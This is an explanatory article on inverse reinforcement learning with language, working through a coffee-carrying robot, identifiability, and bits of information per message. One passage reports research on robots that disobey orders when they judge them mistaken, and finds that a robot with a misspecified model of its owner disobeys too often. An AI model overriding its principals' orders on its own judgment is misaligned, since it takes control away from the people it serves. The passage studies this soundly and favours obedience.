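# Learning what a person values from words as well as demonstrations: inverse reinforcement learning with language

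## What inverse reinforcement learning infers, and how words enter it

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that assigns each situation or action a number for how desirable it is. The machine then learns to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine instead observes behaviour, such as somebody driving, cooking or moving a robot's arm, and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

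Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem for machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and found that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004) used the idea to teach a machine a task from an expert's example in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) assigned a probability to each candidate reward function instead of searching for a single one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assigned a probability to each complete route a person might take, and fitted their model to 100,000 miles of taxi driving around Pittsburgh. All of these early methods learn only from what a person does. People also give orders, explain themselves, complain and say thank you, and a smaller, later body of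 research tries to learn from what they say.

### A robot, a mug of coffee and three things to avoid

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a task small enough to reason about by hand. A robot arm carries a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person, and has to infer which of the three its owner wants it to keep away from.

A *state* is the whole situation at one moment, meaning where the arm, the objects and the person are. An *action* is the movement the arm makes next. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, and a *path* (usually called a "trajectory" in the technical literature) is the sequence of states and actions that results. A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task with many steps, consists of the states, the actions, the rules by which actions change states, and a reward function.

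The reward function usually has a simple form. A *feature*, written φ, is a measurable property of a situation, and its *weight*, written w, expresses how much the person cares about it and in which direction. The reward is the weighted sum:

R = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

In the coffee task, let φ_laptop be 1 if the path passes close to the laptop and 0 otherwise, and do the same for the person and the table. An owner who worries only about the laptop has a negative w_laptop and zeros for the other two weights. If every weight is either zero or one fixed negative number, there are eight possible owners, from one who minds nothing to one who wants the mug kept away from all three. Hwang and colleagues simulated a version with five features, including the distance from the person's face and the angle of the mug. Its weights can also be positive, for owners who like the mug to stay close to something,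 which gives 242 possible preferences.

The weighted sum is an assumption. If the owner cares about something missing from the list of features, such as motor noise, no choice of weights will express it.

### From behaviour to weights

The learner starts with a prior, P(w), which expresses how plausible each set of weights is before any evidence comes in. It then updates by Bayes' rule:

P(w | data) ∝ P(data | w) P(w)

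The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the learner calculates the right-hand side for every candidate w and rescales the results to add up to 1. These rescaled values are the posterior, the learner's new set of probabilities. Most of the difficulty is in calculating the likelihood, P(data | w), which is the probability that a person with weights w would have done what the learner observed. To calculate it, the learner needs a theory of how people act on their wants.

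The usual theory is that people choose better options more often, though not always:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × reward)

Researchers call this noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality, after the physicist whose formula has the same shape. The number β expresses how dependably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random and the learner can conclude nothing from watching. Take two options whose rewards differ by 1: at β = 1 the person picks the better one 73% of the time, at β = 3 about 95%, and as β grows without limit the person never slips. So β also governs how far the learner trusts a single observation. When β is very high, one choice rules out every w under which something else would have been better. When it is low, the same choice only tilts the odds. (In a task with many steps, the reward in the formula can stand for everything the person can expect to collect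 from that action onwards. And some authors turn the parameter upside down: Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, divide by β, so that a high β there means a random person.)

Ramachandran and Amir chose this formula because it satisfied their assumptions and was easy to reason with. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derived it from a more basic premise, that the learner knows only how far the person's choices fall short of the best option on average. The exponential distribution is the one that matches this average and assumes nothing more. The larger the average shortfall, the lower β is. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still introduces the formula as the standard model.

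It allows only for random mistakes. If a stiff shoulder makes an owner's every path swing wide of the table, the error is systematic, and the learner will infer that the owner dislikes the table. This kind of mismatch between how people behave and how the learner assumes they behave is called misspecification.

The learner also has to decide what the person was choosing between. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. If the person chooses among whole routes, each has a probability of one third. If the person chooses one turn at a time, the separate route has a probability of one half and the other two have one quarter each, even though all three are equally good. This question is harder for speech, because nobody can list all the sentences the speaker could have said instead.

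### Seven kinds of message

Abbeel and Ng doubted that asking the owner for the weights would work. They wrote that they could both drive but did not believe they could specify a reward function for driving well, and that people who teach a teenager to drive mostly show how. In a footnote, they granted that the driver's goal may be easy to state in English, perhaps as "personal happiness". But a machine cannot observe happiness in the road data it collects. Words help a learner only as far as it can connect them to features or paths, which researchers call grounding.

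Short of reciting weights, the owner of the coffee robot can still do and say a good deal.

| Message | In the coffee task | What it is evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The owner guides the arm to the goal, and the path bends round the laptop | An action |
| Teaching demonstration | The owner guides the arm in a needlessly wide loop round the laptop, for the robot's benefit | An action, and the lesson the owner meant it to carry |
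| Instruction | "Take the left-hand path." | An action |
| Description | "It's bad to be near the laptop." | A feature |
| Comparison | The owner watches two paths and picks the second | A ranking |
| Rationale | "The second, because it stays away from the laptop." | The feature behind a ranking |
| Praise | "Nice work", after a delivery | A past deed |

The demonstration has several possible explanations. Hwang and colleagues point out that an owner who demonstrates such a path may want the mug away from the laptop, close to the person, or both, or may simply like curved movements. A teaching demonstration can settle more, because the owner has a watcher in mind. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; originally from 2016) illustrates the difference with the example of cooking chicken. Someone making dinner works efficiently and avoids contaminating other food, while someone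 teaching a beginner also makes sure the beginner sees them wash their hands after touching the raw meat. A pupil who knows that this is a lesson can conclude that the washing matters.

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) sort utterances about behaviour by what they refer to, using the example of a household robot learning where to recharge. "Great job" refers to what the robot has just done, so the robot credits every feature of that behaviour, relevant or not. "You should have gone to the living room" refers to an action the robot failed to take, and the robot still has to work out what was good about it. "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" refers directly to the relevant feature. Praise is also hard to interpret because it can depend on expectations. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded and punished relative to what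 they had expected, so an owner's "nice work" means that the robot's path was better than the one the owner expected, though another path might have been better still.

When the reward is a weighted sum, a comparison between two paths divides the space of possible weights with a flat boundary, and if the choice is noise-free, the learner discards the weights on one side. If the paths differ in several ways, the learner cannot tell from the comparison alone which difference decided the owner's choice, but the owner can identify it by adding a rationale.

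Grammar is a poor guide to these categories. "Keep away from the laptop" is phrased as an order, and Hwang and colleagues call such sentences instructions. But it functions as a description, because it picks out a feature rather than a particular movement and still applies when somebody rearranges the table.

### How a sentence enters the formula

To learn from words, the robot needs a likelihood for them, P(utterance | w), which is the probability that an owner with weights w would say that utterance. A model that gives this probability is called a *speaker model*. Jeon and colleagues build one from the noisy-choice formula. A sentence has no reward of its own, so they match each sentence with the paths that agree with it and assume that the owner tends to pick sentences whose paths have high reward on average. The learner can then multiply the likelihood of the words by the likelihoods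 of demonstrations, comparisons and praise, and use them all in a single posterior.

The multiplication is valid only if the messages are independent given w, which they are not when people talk while moving. For example, an owner who says "Stay away" while steering the mug around the laptop means the laptop, but the words don't name it and the movement alone could mean several things. Hwang and colleagues therefore built their system to interpret the words and the movement together.

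Learners also differ in how much they infer from a sentence. A *literal listener* uses only its conventional meaning. A *pragmatic listener* also considers why the speaker said this rather than something else. Suppose the owner says "Keep away from the laptop." The literal listener drops every candidate in which w_laptop is zero and leaves the other two weights as uncertain as before. The pragmatic listener also infers that the owner probably does not mind the mug coming close to them, because the owner could have said "the laptop and me" but did not.

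That inference is often sound, and it saves the owner from having to say more. But perhaps the owner thought it too obvious to mention that people don't want hot coffee moved past their faces. In that case the pragmatic listener has drawn a false conclusion, while the literal listener has only stayed uncertain. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) states the general risk that a listener with a wrong model of the speaker will make wrong inferences.

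### Orders to obey and evidence to keep

An utterance can be both a command and evidence about lasting preferences. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) give the example of a customer telling a booking assistant, "I'd like the JetBlue flight." This tells the assistant which flight to book. Suppose that flight is also expensive. An assistant that learned only from the booking might conclude that the customer likes expensive JetBlue flights. The wording suggests that the airline mattered, and the customer may still prefer to pay less, other things being equal. The assistant will need this evidence the next time the customer travels, because the old command won't apply to a different set of flights.

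How much this matters depends on the *horizon*, the number of decisions the learner will make alone after hearing the speaker. A coffee robot that makes one delivery while its owner watches needs to know only which way to go, but a robot that will serve the household for years, including in rooms the owner has not yet furnished, needs to know the weights.

The two uses can also conflict. Milli and colleagues compared a robot that carries out every order with one that estimates w from all the orders so far and takes the best action under that estimate. In their model, each round is independent of the last and the person is noisily rational. If the robot's model of the person is correct, acting on the posterior mean of w never does worse in expectation than obeying, and it does better over time if the person sometimes errs. The robot gains only by disobeying, when the person's earlier orders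 suggest that the latest one is a mistake.

The result depends heavily on the robot having the correct model. When Milli and colleagues left out features that the person cared about, the robot disobeyed more than it should and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. For example, a coffee robot whose model omits the laptop would have no reason to go around it, and might well treat the owner's order to do so as a mistake and go straight across. Adding unnecessary features did less harm. The robot became more obedient and still did better than a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

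Language may help a learner in two ways, and it may do one without the other. It may add *information*, so that the learner's posterior narrows after fewer messages than it would take with demonstrations alone. It may also add *reliability*, so that the learner settles on the right weights even when its model of the person is somewhat wrong. The robot that took its owner's silence about the hot coffee for consent narrowed its posterior quickly, but on the wrong weights. Whether speech adds information, reliability, both or neither may well differ between rows of the table, and it depends on whether people's words match what they want, which can't be derived from a formula.

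## What behaviour alone leaves undecided

Even if the owner of the coffee robot gave demonstrations forever and the robot recorded every movement perfectly, the robot might still be unable to work out what the owner wants. A reward function is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would rule out every other reward function. When two reward functions predict exactly the same behaviour, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them.

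The simplest rival explanation is a reward of zero everywhere. If the owner wants nothing, every path is equally good, including the one the owner took. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, and the zero reward is always among them. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still gives the all-zero reward as an example of why the problem has no unique answer. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) add another trivial solution, a reward that is positive for whatever the owner did and zero for anything else.

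The noisy-choice formula lets us reject the zero reward, because it implies that an owner who wanted nothing would move at random and would be very unlikely to avoid the laptop consistently. Other reward functions could still explain the behaviour.

### Shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell described the best-known family of rivals in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and let γ, the discount factor, be a number below 1 by which rewards shrink in importance with each further step. If action a leads from state s to state s', replace the reward R by

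R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

This is called potential shaping. Along a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens between each later pair of neighbouring brackets. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left, and its first term shrinks towards zero as n grows. The value of every path that starts at s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of the paths and the best policy stay the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from rescaling, any other change to the reward may alter the best policy unless one assumes more about the environment.

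In a small version of the coffee task, the arm starts at a fork and γ is 0.9. Swinging left takes the mug past the laptop, swinging right avoids it, and either way one more step reaches the goal. The owner's reward is −1 for having the mug beside the laptop. If Φ is −1 beside the laptop and 0 everywhere else, the shaped reward is 0 beside the laptop and −0.9 for the swing that leads there. The left-hand path totals −0.9 under both rewards, because the original −1 arrives one step later and is discounted. A robot that watches its owner swing right every time therefore cannot tell whether the owner is worried about the laptop or just dislikes swinging left.

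Noisy behaviour does not help with this. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that in the noisy-choice formula, an action's probability depends only on how its long-run value compares with those of the other actions in the same state. Shaping moves all of those values by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. Cao and colleagues count how much remains undetermined. With n states and k actions, there are n × k unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, and n remain free. In a task with 100 states and four actions, perfect knowledge of the owner's habits supplies only 300 of the 400 numbers needed to determine the rewards.

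*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits this result partly to econometrics, where Magnac and Thesmar published a version in 2002. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends it to continuous states and actions, such as the positions and angles of a real arm, and proves that the squared error in the estimated weights falls in proportion to 1/n after n demonstrations. But the paper's measure of error excludes differences in reward that leave behaviour unchanged, so the fast convergence applies only to the part of the reward that demonstrations can reveal.

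In practice, designers remove many of these rival explanations when they choose a short list of features. If the list includes closeness to the laptop but nothing about leftward swings, the robot cannot infer the second explanation, even though the demonstrations don't rule it out.

### What unlimited data would settle

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of these ambiguities. The researchers treat each kind of data as a function of the true reward, and group together all reward functions that would produce the same data. With unlimited data, a learner can identify the group that contains the true reward but cannot narrow the possibilities further. The table gives their results for five kinds of data, assuming that the environment stays the same and that the learner has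 the right model of the person.

| Unlimited data | What stays undecided |
|---|---|
| The best actions in every state | Everything except which actions are best |
| Noisily rational actions, with β known | Shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole paths | Shaping that gives every starting state the same Φ, and rewards in places no path reaches |
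| Noisy comparisons of fragments of paths | Only the rewards for events that cannot happen |
| Noise-free comparisons of fragments | The scale of the reward, sometimes more, and the rewards for impossible events |

A person who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more than one who never does, because the frequency of the mistakes shows how much better one option is than another. If the owner chooses the first of two paths 73% of the time at β = 1, the robot can calculate that the paths' rewards differ by 1. If the owner always chooses the first path, the robot learns only that it is better. Skalse and colleagues warn that this calculation depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing every pair compared many times. The robot must also know β, because the formula contains only the product of β and the reward. An owner with strong preferences and a low β can therefore look the same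 as one with weak preferences and a high β.

How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the learned reward is used for. Skalse and colleagues found that most of these kinds of data are enough to compute a best policy for the environment where the learner collected them. Noise-free comparisons of fragments are an exception when outcomes depend on chance, because they only rank the outcomes. Choosing a policy also requires knowing whether a safe, middling path is better than a gamble between a good one and a bad one.

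Trouble starts when the environment changes. Suppose somebody moves the laptop to the right-hand side of the fork. If the robot has stored its −0.9 as a penalty for moving next to the laptop, it will go left, as the owner would wish. If it has stored the same number as a penalty for swinging left, it will go right and carry the coffee past the laptop. No demonstration in the old layout could have told the robot which penalty to store, since swinging right never led to the laptop there. Skalse and colleagues proved a general and rather drastic version. Wherever an action has different consequences in the new environment, many kinds of data from the old one place no limit at all on its expected reward. (The proof relies on rewards that can depend on the state that follows an action.)

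### Watching the same person in different rooms

The obvious remedy is to move the laptop and ask the owner to demonstrate again. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh distinguished two kinds of ambiguity, only one of which this can resolve. Adding a constant to the reward or multiplying it by a positive number never changes which behaviour is best in any room, and they regard such differences as superficial. They call the remaining ambiguity "experimental", and it disappears when the learner can watch the person in enough well-chosen environments. The number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the desired precision.

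*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) gives a simple procedure for finding a person's lasting reward for each state, which lies between −1 and 1. In every state, the person can either stay or leave for a neutral state worth 0, and the learner adds a known bonus for staying. If the person stays, the lasting reward plus the bonus must be at least 0, and if the person leaves, it must be at most 0. The learner sets each bonus to cancel the midpoint of the remaining range, so each choice halves that range. Ten rounds reduce a range of 2 to about 0.002, for all the states at once. In the coffee task, this would mean finding the smallest payment for which the owner would tolerate a mug beside the laptop.

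A household robot cannot usually set its owner such tasks, so Amin and colleagues also considered tasks that come in any order. In their example, a person gets coffee, drives and deals with coworkers during a working day, while their concern for health, money and morals stays constant. The robot proposes a way of doing each task, and the person demonstrates only if the proposal is noticeably worse than what they would have done. Amin and colleagues proved an upper limit on the number of these demonstrations, and the limit grows roughly with the square of the number of unknown weights. The robot may never identify the reward in this setting. If every day brings the same task, it learns nothing new, but it can do that task by copying the person. Amin and colleagues assume throughout that the human "cannot directly communicate" the lasting reward.

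Cao and colleagues showed that observing a person in two environments can be enough to recover the reward up to a constant, even if the learner chooses neither environment. A person's choices depend on both the immediate reward of an action and the value of where it leads, and one environment always combines these in the same way. A second environment lets the learner separate them if its actions have sufficiently different consequences. A different discount factor can also separate them, as when two people want the same things but one is more patient. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which this works for two and for three such people. If the environments are nearly alike, however, small errors in the observed behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

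The most recent theorem, from Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, concerns how to choose the environments in which to collect demonstrations. They note that a laboratory can easily change an object's position, weight or friction, whereas every demonstration takes up a skilled person's time. Their algorithm first goes through the available environments in turn to form a rough estimate of the reward, then selects the environment where each further demonstration would add the most information. After n rounds, the loss from acting on the learned reward falls roughly as 1/n, even in the worst of the available environments, and the rate does not depend on how many there are. In an environment outside the set, some error may remain that further demonstrations cannot remove. In their experiments, the method needed up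 to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods.

These results are strong, but they all assume that the learner knows how the person turns wants into actions. Under that assumption, the ambiguity of a single room looks like a practical inconvenience. Villin and colleagues, for example, assume a known noise level. When that assumption is wrong, their guarantee loosens in proportion to how far the person falls short of the best behaviour.

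### Goals and planning errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that knowledge. They call whatever connects a person's wants to their actions a *planner*, a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and blunders. The learner looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π, where π is the person's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner already knows π perfectly in every situation, so moving the laptop cannot reveal anything new.

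Armstrong and Mindermann begin by showing that every reward function fits a person's policy π. Any reward function R can be paired with a planner that ignores R and always returns π, so the policy puts no restriction on the reward. A robot can't avoid this problem by hedging. They cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever the robot does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

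Scientists usually deal with contrived explanations, such as a planner that ignores its goals, by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measured the simplicity of each planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, a standard formal version of Occam's razor. Three absurd pairs are very simple by this measure. The first is a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero. The second is a planner that chooses the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for everything else. The third is a planner that chooses the smallest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever π does and 0 for everything else.

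In the simplest pair that fits the behaviour, applying the planner to the reward gives π. A few more lines of code turn π into any of the three absurd pairs, so none of them can be much longer than the simplest pair.

A sensible account of a person is probably much longer. It would have to state, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number sways what people will pay, and why it sways them more for chocolate than for wine. Opinions about what counts as irrational also differ between cultures, and the same person may change their mind about it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that the sensible account is longer and call this a conjecture, so it is less secure than the rest of their argument.

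Their most worrying example does not depend on a conjecture. For any planner p, define an opposite planner −p such that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. If p is rational, −p is anti-rational and always picks the worst action for the goal it is given. So "rational with R" and "anti-rational with −R" predict identical behaviour in every room. The owner may want the mug kept away from the laptop and steer it well, or may want coffee on the keyboard and always make the movement that serves this wish worst. The two explanations are almost equally simple, because their programs differ only in the sign of the weights and in whether they search for the largest or smallest value. A robot that adopted the second explanation and planned competently would take the mug straight to the laptop.

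Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a loophole in the argument. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the right answer is very short. They reply that any reasonable language can briefly express the few operations they use. They also argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length would not fix the simplicity rule.

A designer can still assume that people are noisily rational, but that assumption has to come from the designer because it can't be learned from the data. People judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people share assumptions that did not come from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a small number of them will be enough.

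### Whether an utterance is just one more act

If the owner says "I want the mug kept away from the laptop", nobody would take the anti-rational reading seriously, but the sentence itself may not be what rules it out.

Armstrong and Mindermann's definitions count speech as behaviour, because their policy π covers human action in all situations and speaking is an action. The anti-rational owner, who always does what serves their wishes worst, would ask for the opposite of what they want. Adding the owner's sentences to the data means π must cover those too, but their proof still holds. They also don't think the learner can simply ask people how rational they are, since the answers vary with things as trivial as the order of the questions. Jeon and colleagues have a far more practical outlook, but they too treat a sentence as one more noisy choice.

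In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice holds a strong hand and matches Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her cards are better. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that his cards are better. Her action fits both goals, even though they are exact opposites in this hand. If someone could read the program in Alice's head and found that it estimated her chance of winning from the cards, that would suggest she wants the money. But this works only if the labels in the program mean what they seem to mean, and using anything Alice says as evidence likewise requires that her words mean what they seem to mean.

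Speech has an advantage over demonstrations because the robot can learn what words mean from how other people use them. Hwang and colleagues build on the premise that language specifies "what" is important, which assumes that the robot can know what the words refer to. This is reasonable, since people other than the owner use the word "laptop" for the same objects. They often use it in sentences that don't involve anyone's wishes, such as "the laptop is on the table", and the robot can check its understanding against thousands of these. A swing of the arm has no comparable record of use. A robot that knows the language therefore starts with a connection between sentences and features that it didn't have to infer from this owner's behaviour. It still has to assume that people mostly mean what they say, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, but not one about how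 well people plan.

This argument works better for some words than for others. A learner can pick up "laptop", "near" and "left" without any theory of people's goals. "Want" and "bad" are harder, because people learn to use them partly by seeing what others pursue and avoid, which presupposes that people tend to pursue what they want. If everyone were anti-rational, "want" would have become attached to the reverse of everyone's goals, and the owner's sentence would still fit the reversed reading. The theorem therefore still holds, but the reversal now has to apply to the whole community. To believe that one owner among ordinary speakers is anti-rational, the robot would have to suppose that this person always acts against their own wishes and always misreports those wishes to match the actions.

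A person's words and movements tend to misrepresent what they want for different reasons. The owner with the stiff shoulder can still say "I don't mind about the table." When the two disagree, the robot has a reason to doubt its model of one of them. Comparing them doesn't help if the same mistake affects both, as when the owner has a false belief about what heat does to a laptop, and it helps less if people describe their own wishes badly.

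### Which ambiguities a sentence removes

At the fork, "It's the laptop I'm worried about" attaches the penalty to the laptop instead of the leftward swing, so the robot will still behave properly when somebody moves the laptop. No number of demonstrations in the old layout could make that distinction. A sentence also helps when two features always occur together. If the laptop never leaves the table, demonstrations reveal only the sum of the two weights, but the owner can say which object matters. Words can also describe situations that the demonstrations don't cover. "Never take it into the baby's room" is informative because the owner has never taken it there.

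*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out that a robot with only demonstrations also cannot know whether a person who seems indifferent to a feature really is. In its method, ASQ, the robot tells the person which feature it is unsure about, and the person then gives another demonstration with that feature in mind. The person could also settle the matter by saying "I don't care how close it gets to the table."

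Language usually leaves exact trade-offs open. "Keep away from the laptop" fits a weight of −1 and a weight of −10 equally well, so the robot can't infer from it how long a detour is worthwhile, or whether to pass close to the laptop if the only other route goes past the owner's face. "The laptop matters much more than the table" narrows the ratio of the two weights but doesn't fix it. People could in principle state numbers, but few know their own weights, and the bonuses of Amin and colleagues would be a more reliable way to find them. This is a reason to use both language and behaviour as evidence. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each settles something that the other leaves open. They did not analyse language, but their definition would cover any utterance that depends only on the speaker's reward.

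Words usually leave the overall scale of the reward undecided too. Two owners may both say that they care "a lot" about their laptops without meaning the same amount. This makes no difference if the robot only weighs one person's wishes against each other. It matters when the robot has to add the owner's reward to something measured in other units, such as a bonus for quick delivery or the wishes of a second person in the house.

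## How much each kind of message tells: a worked calculation

A robot that can learn from movements, sentences and praise needs a common measure for them, or it has no way to decide which to ask for next. Jeon and colleagues provide the basis for one in a scheme they call reward-rational implicit choice. The robot treats every message as a choice from a set of options, C, containing everything the person could have done or said. It also needs a mapping, ψ, from each option to a path, so that even the press of a button has a reward. The noisy-choice formula then gives the probability that a person with weights w picks option c:

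P(c | w) = exp(β × R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × R(ψ(c′)))

where R is the total reward along a path and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. If an option stands for several paths, the robot averages their rewards.

| Message | Options the owner chose from | Path each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every path the owner could have shown | That path |
| Comparison | The two paths on display | That path |
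| Instruction or description | The sentences the owner might have used | Any path that fits the sentence |
| Praise or criticism | "Good" or "bad" | For "good", the robot's path; for "bad", the path the owner expected |
| Correction | The pushes the owner could have given the arm | The robot's path, bent to follow the push |
| Switching off | Pressing the button or leaving it alone | Stopping there, or carrying on |

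In a comparison, the robot knows the options because it displayed them. In the other rows it usually has to guess them, which is why Jeon and colleagues call the choice implicit. The scheme also covers evidence nobody meant to send. If people could have walked across a carpet and it is still pristine, they probably avoided it on purpose. Teaching demonstrations fit the scheme less well, because the owner chooses them for their effect on the robot's beliefs. With a rationale, the owner chooses a sentence as well as a path.

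### Counting in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain the robot is. If it gives each candidate owner a probability p, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

and the unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If the eight possible owners in the simplest coffee task are all equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The *information gain* of a message is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it. This measures only how much the robot's beliefs have sharpened, whether or not they are right.

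### Choosing between two routes

Suppose one route takes the mug past the laptop and the person, and the other takes it past the table. The owner takes the route that passes fewer objects they mind about, and tosses a coin if the numbers are equal. (This is the formula above with a very high β.) The robot sees the owner take the table route.

| What the owner minds | Minded objects on the laptop-and-person route | Minded objects on the table route | Chance of taking the table route | Probability afterwards |
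|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/11 |
| Table | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/11 |
| Person and table | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/11 |
| Laptop | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/11 |
| Laptop and table | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/11 |
| Laptop and person | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2/11 |
| All three | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2/11 |

The chances in the fourth column add up to 5½, and dividing each of them by 5½ gives the last column. Three owners now have a probability of 1/11 and four have 2/11, so the entropy is

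3/11 × log₂ 11 + 8/11 × log₂ 5.5 = 0.943 + 1.789 = 2.732 bits

The demonstration gives the robot about 0.27 bits of information. It raises the combined probability of the four owners who mind about the laptop from 50% to 7/11, or 64%. This gain is modest even though it assumes an owner who never makes mistakes. If the owner is noisily rational with β = 1, the gain falls to 0.07 bits.

Now suppose the owner says "Take the table route", and the only other thing they might have said was "Take the other one." These sentences stand for the same two paths, so the numbers stay the same and the robot again gains 0.27 bits, as it did from the owner's movement. It gains the same amount if the owner watches videos of both routes and clicks on the table one, because the owner is still making the same choice between the same two paths.

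Changing the alternatives has a much larger effect. If there were a third route, no longer than the others, that passed nothing, an owner who minds about the table would never take the table route. Of the four possible owners who don't mind about the table, the one who minds about nothing would take that route a third of the time, and the other three would take it half the time. After the same movement of the arm, the probabilities of these four become 2/11, 3/11, 3/11 and 3/11, and the entropy falls to 1.98 bits, a gain of 1.02 bits.

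But the owner may not have noticed the clear route. In that case they were choosing between two routes, and there is still a 4/11 chance that the table matters. The robot has set that chance to zero, and under Bayes' rule no later evidence can raise it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines errors like this, where the robot is wrong about which options the person was choosing from. The damage varied widely with the type of mistake, and under certain conditions the expected loss was zero. The paper suggests that a robot could watch for implausible combinations of options and feedback, and ask the person what they had in mind.

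### "Keep away from the laptop"

A literal listener rules out the four owners who don't mind about the laptop and keeps the other four equally likely. The entropy falls from 3 bits to log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the listener gains 1 bit of information.

If the robot takes the sentence as a complete list of the owner's concerns, it keeps only the hypothesis that the owner cares about the laptop and nothing else. Entropy falls to zero, a gain of 3 bits, which is the maximum. If the list was incomplete, the robot is now certain of the wrong answer, and no later message can correct it.

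Many cases fall between these two. Suppose the robot assumes that owners give a complete list half the time and otherwise name just one of the things they mind about, picked at random. An owner who minds only about the laptop is then certain to say "Keep away from the laptop." An owner who minds about two objects, one of them the laptop, says it with probability ½ × ½ = 1/4, and one who minds about all three says it with probability ½ × ⅓ = 1/6. After rescaling, the probabilities are 60% for the laptop alone, 15% for each of the two pairs that include it, and 10% for all three. The robot gains 1.40 bits and still gives a 25% chance that the person matters.

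Jeon and colleagues' formula can also give a lower figure than the literal listener's. It evaluates a sentence by the paths that fit it, and in the room with two routes, only the table route keeps away from the laptop. If the owner's alternative was "Keep away from the table", the sentence represents the same choice between routes as the order did, and the gain is 0.27 bits. The robot gets the full bit only if it treats the sentence as a claim about a feature rather than a way of picking out a route in this room.

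### What "good" means

The robot takes the table route on its own and the owner says "Good." If owners say this whenever the robot hasn't passed anything they mind about, the robot can infer that the table doesn't matter to this owner, which leaves four possible owners and gains 1 bit. If "good" means "better than the other route", it is a comparison and gains 0.27 bits. If the owner expected the table route, "good" and "bad" both stand for the same path in Jeon and colleagues' scheme, so the praise carries no information.

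| Message and how the robot reads it | Bits gained | Chance the laptop matters | Chance the table matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table route, chosen from two | 0.27 | 64% | 36% |
| Table route, with a clear route also open | 1.02 | 55% | 0% |
| "Keep away from the laptop", literal | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| The same sentence, complete half the time | 1.40 | 100% | 25% |
| The same sentence, always complete | 3 | 100% | 0% |
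| "Good", meaning "you passed nothing I mind" | 1 | 50% | 0% |
| "Good", meaning "better than the other route" | 0.27 | 64% | 36% |
| "Good", when the owner expected that route | 0 | 50% | 50% |

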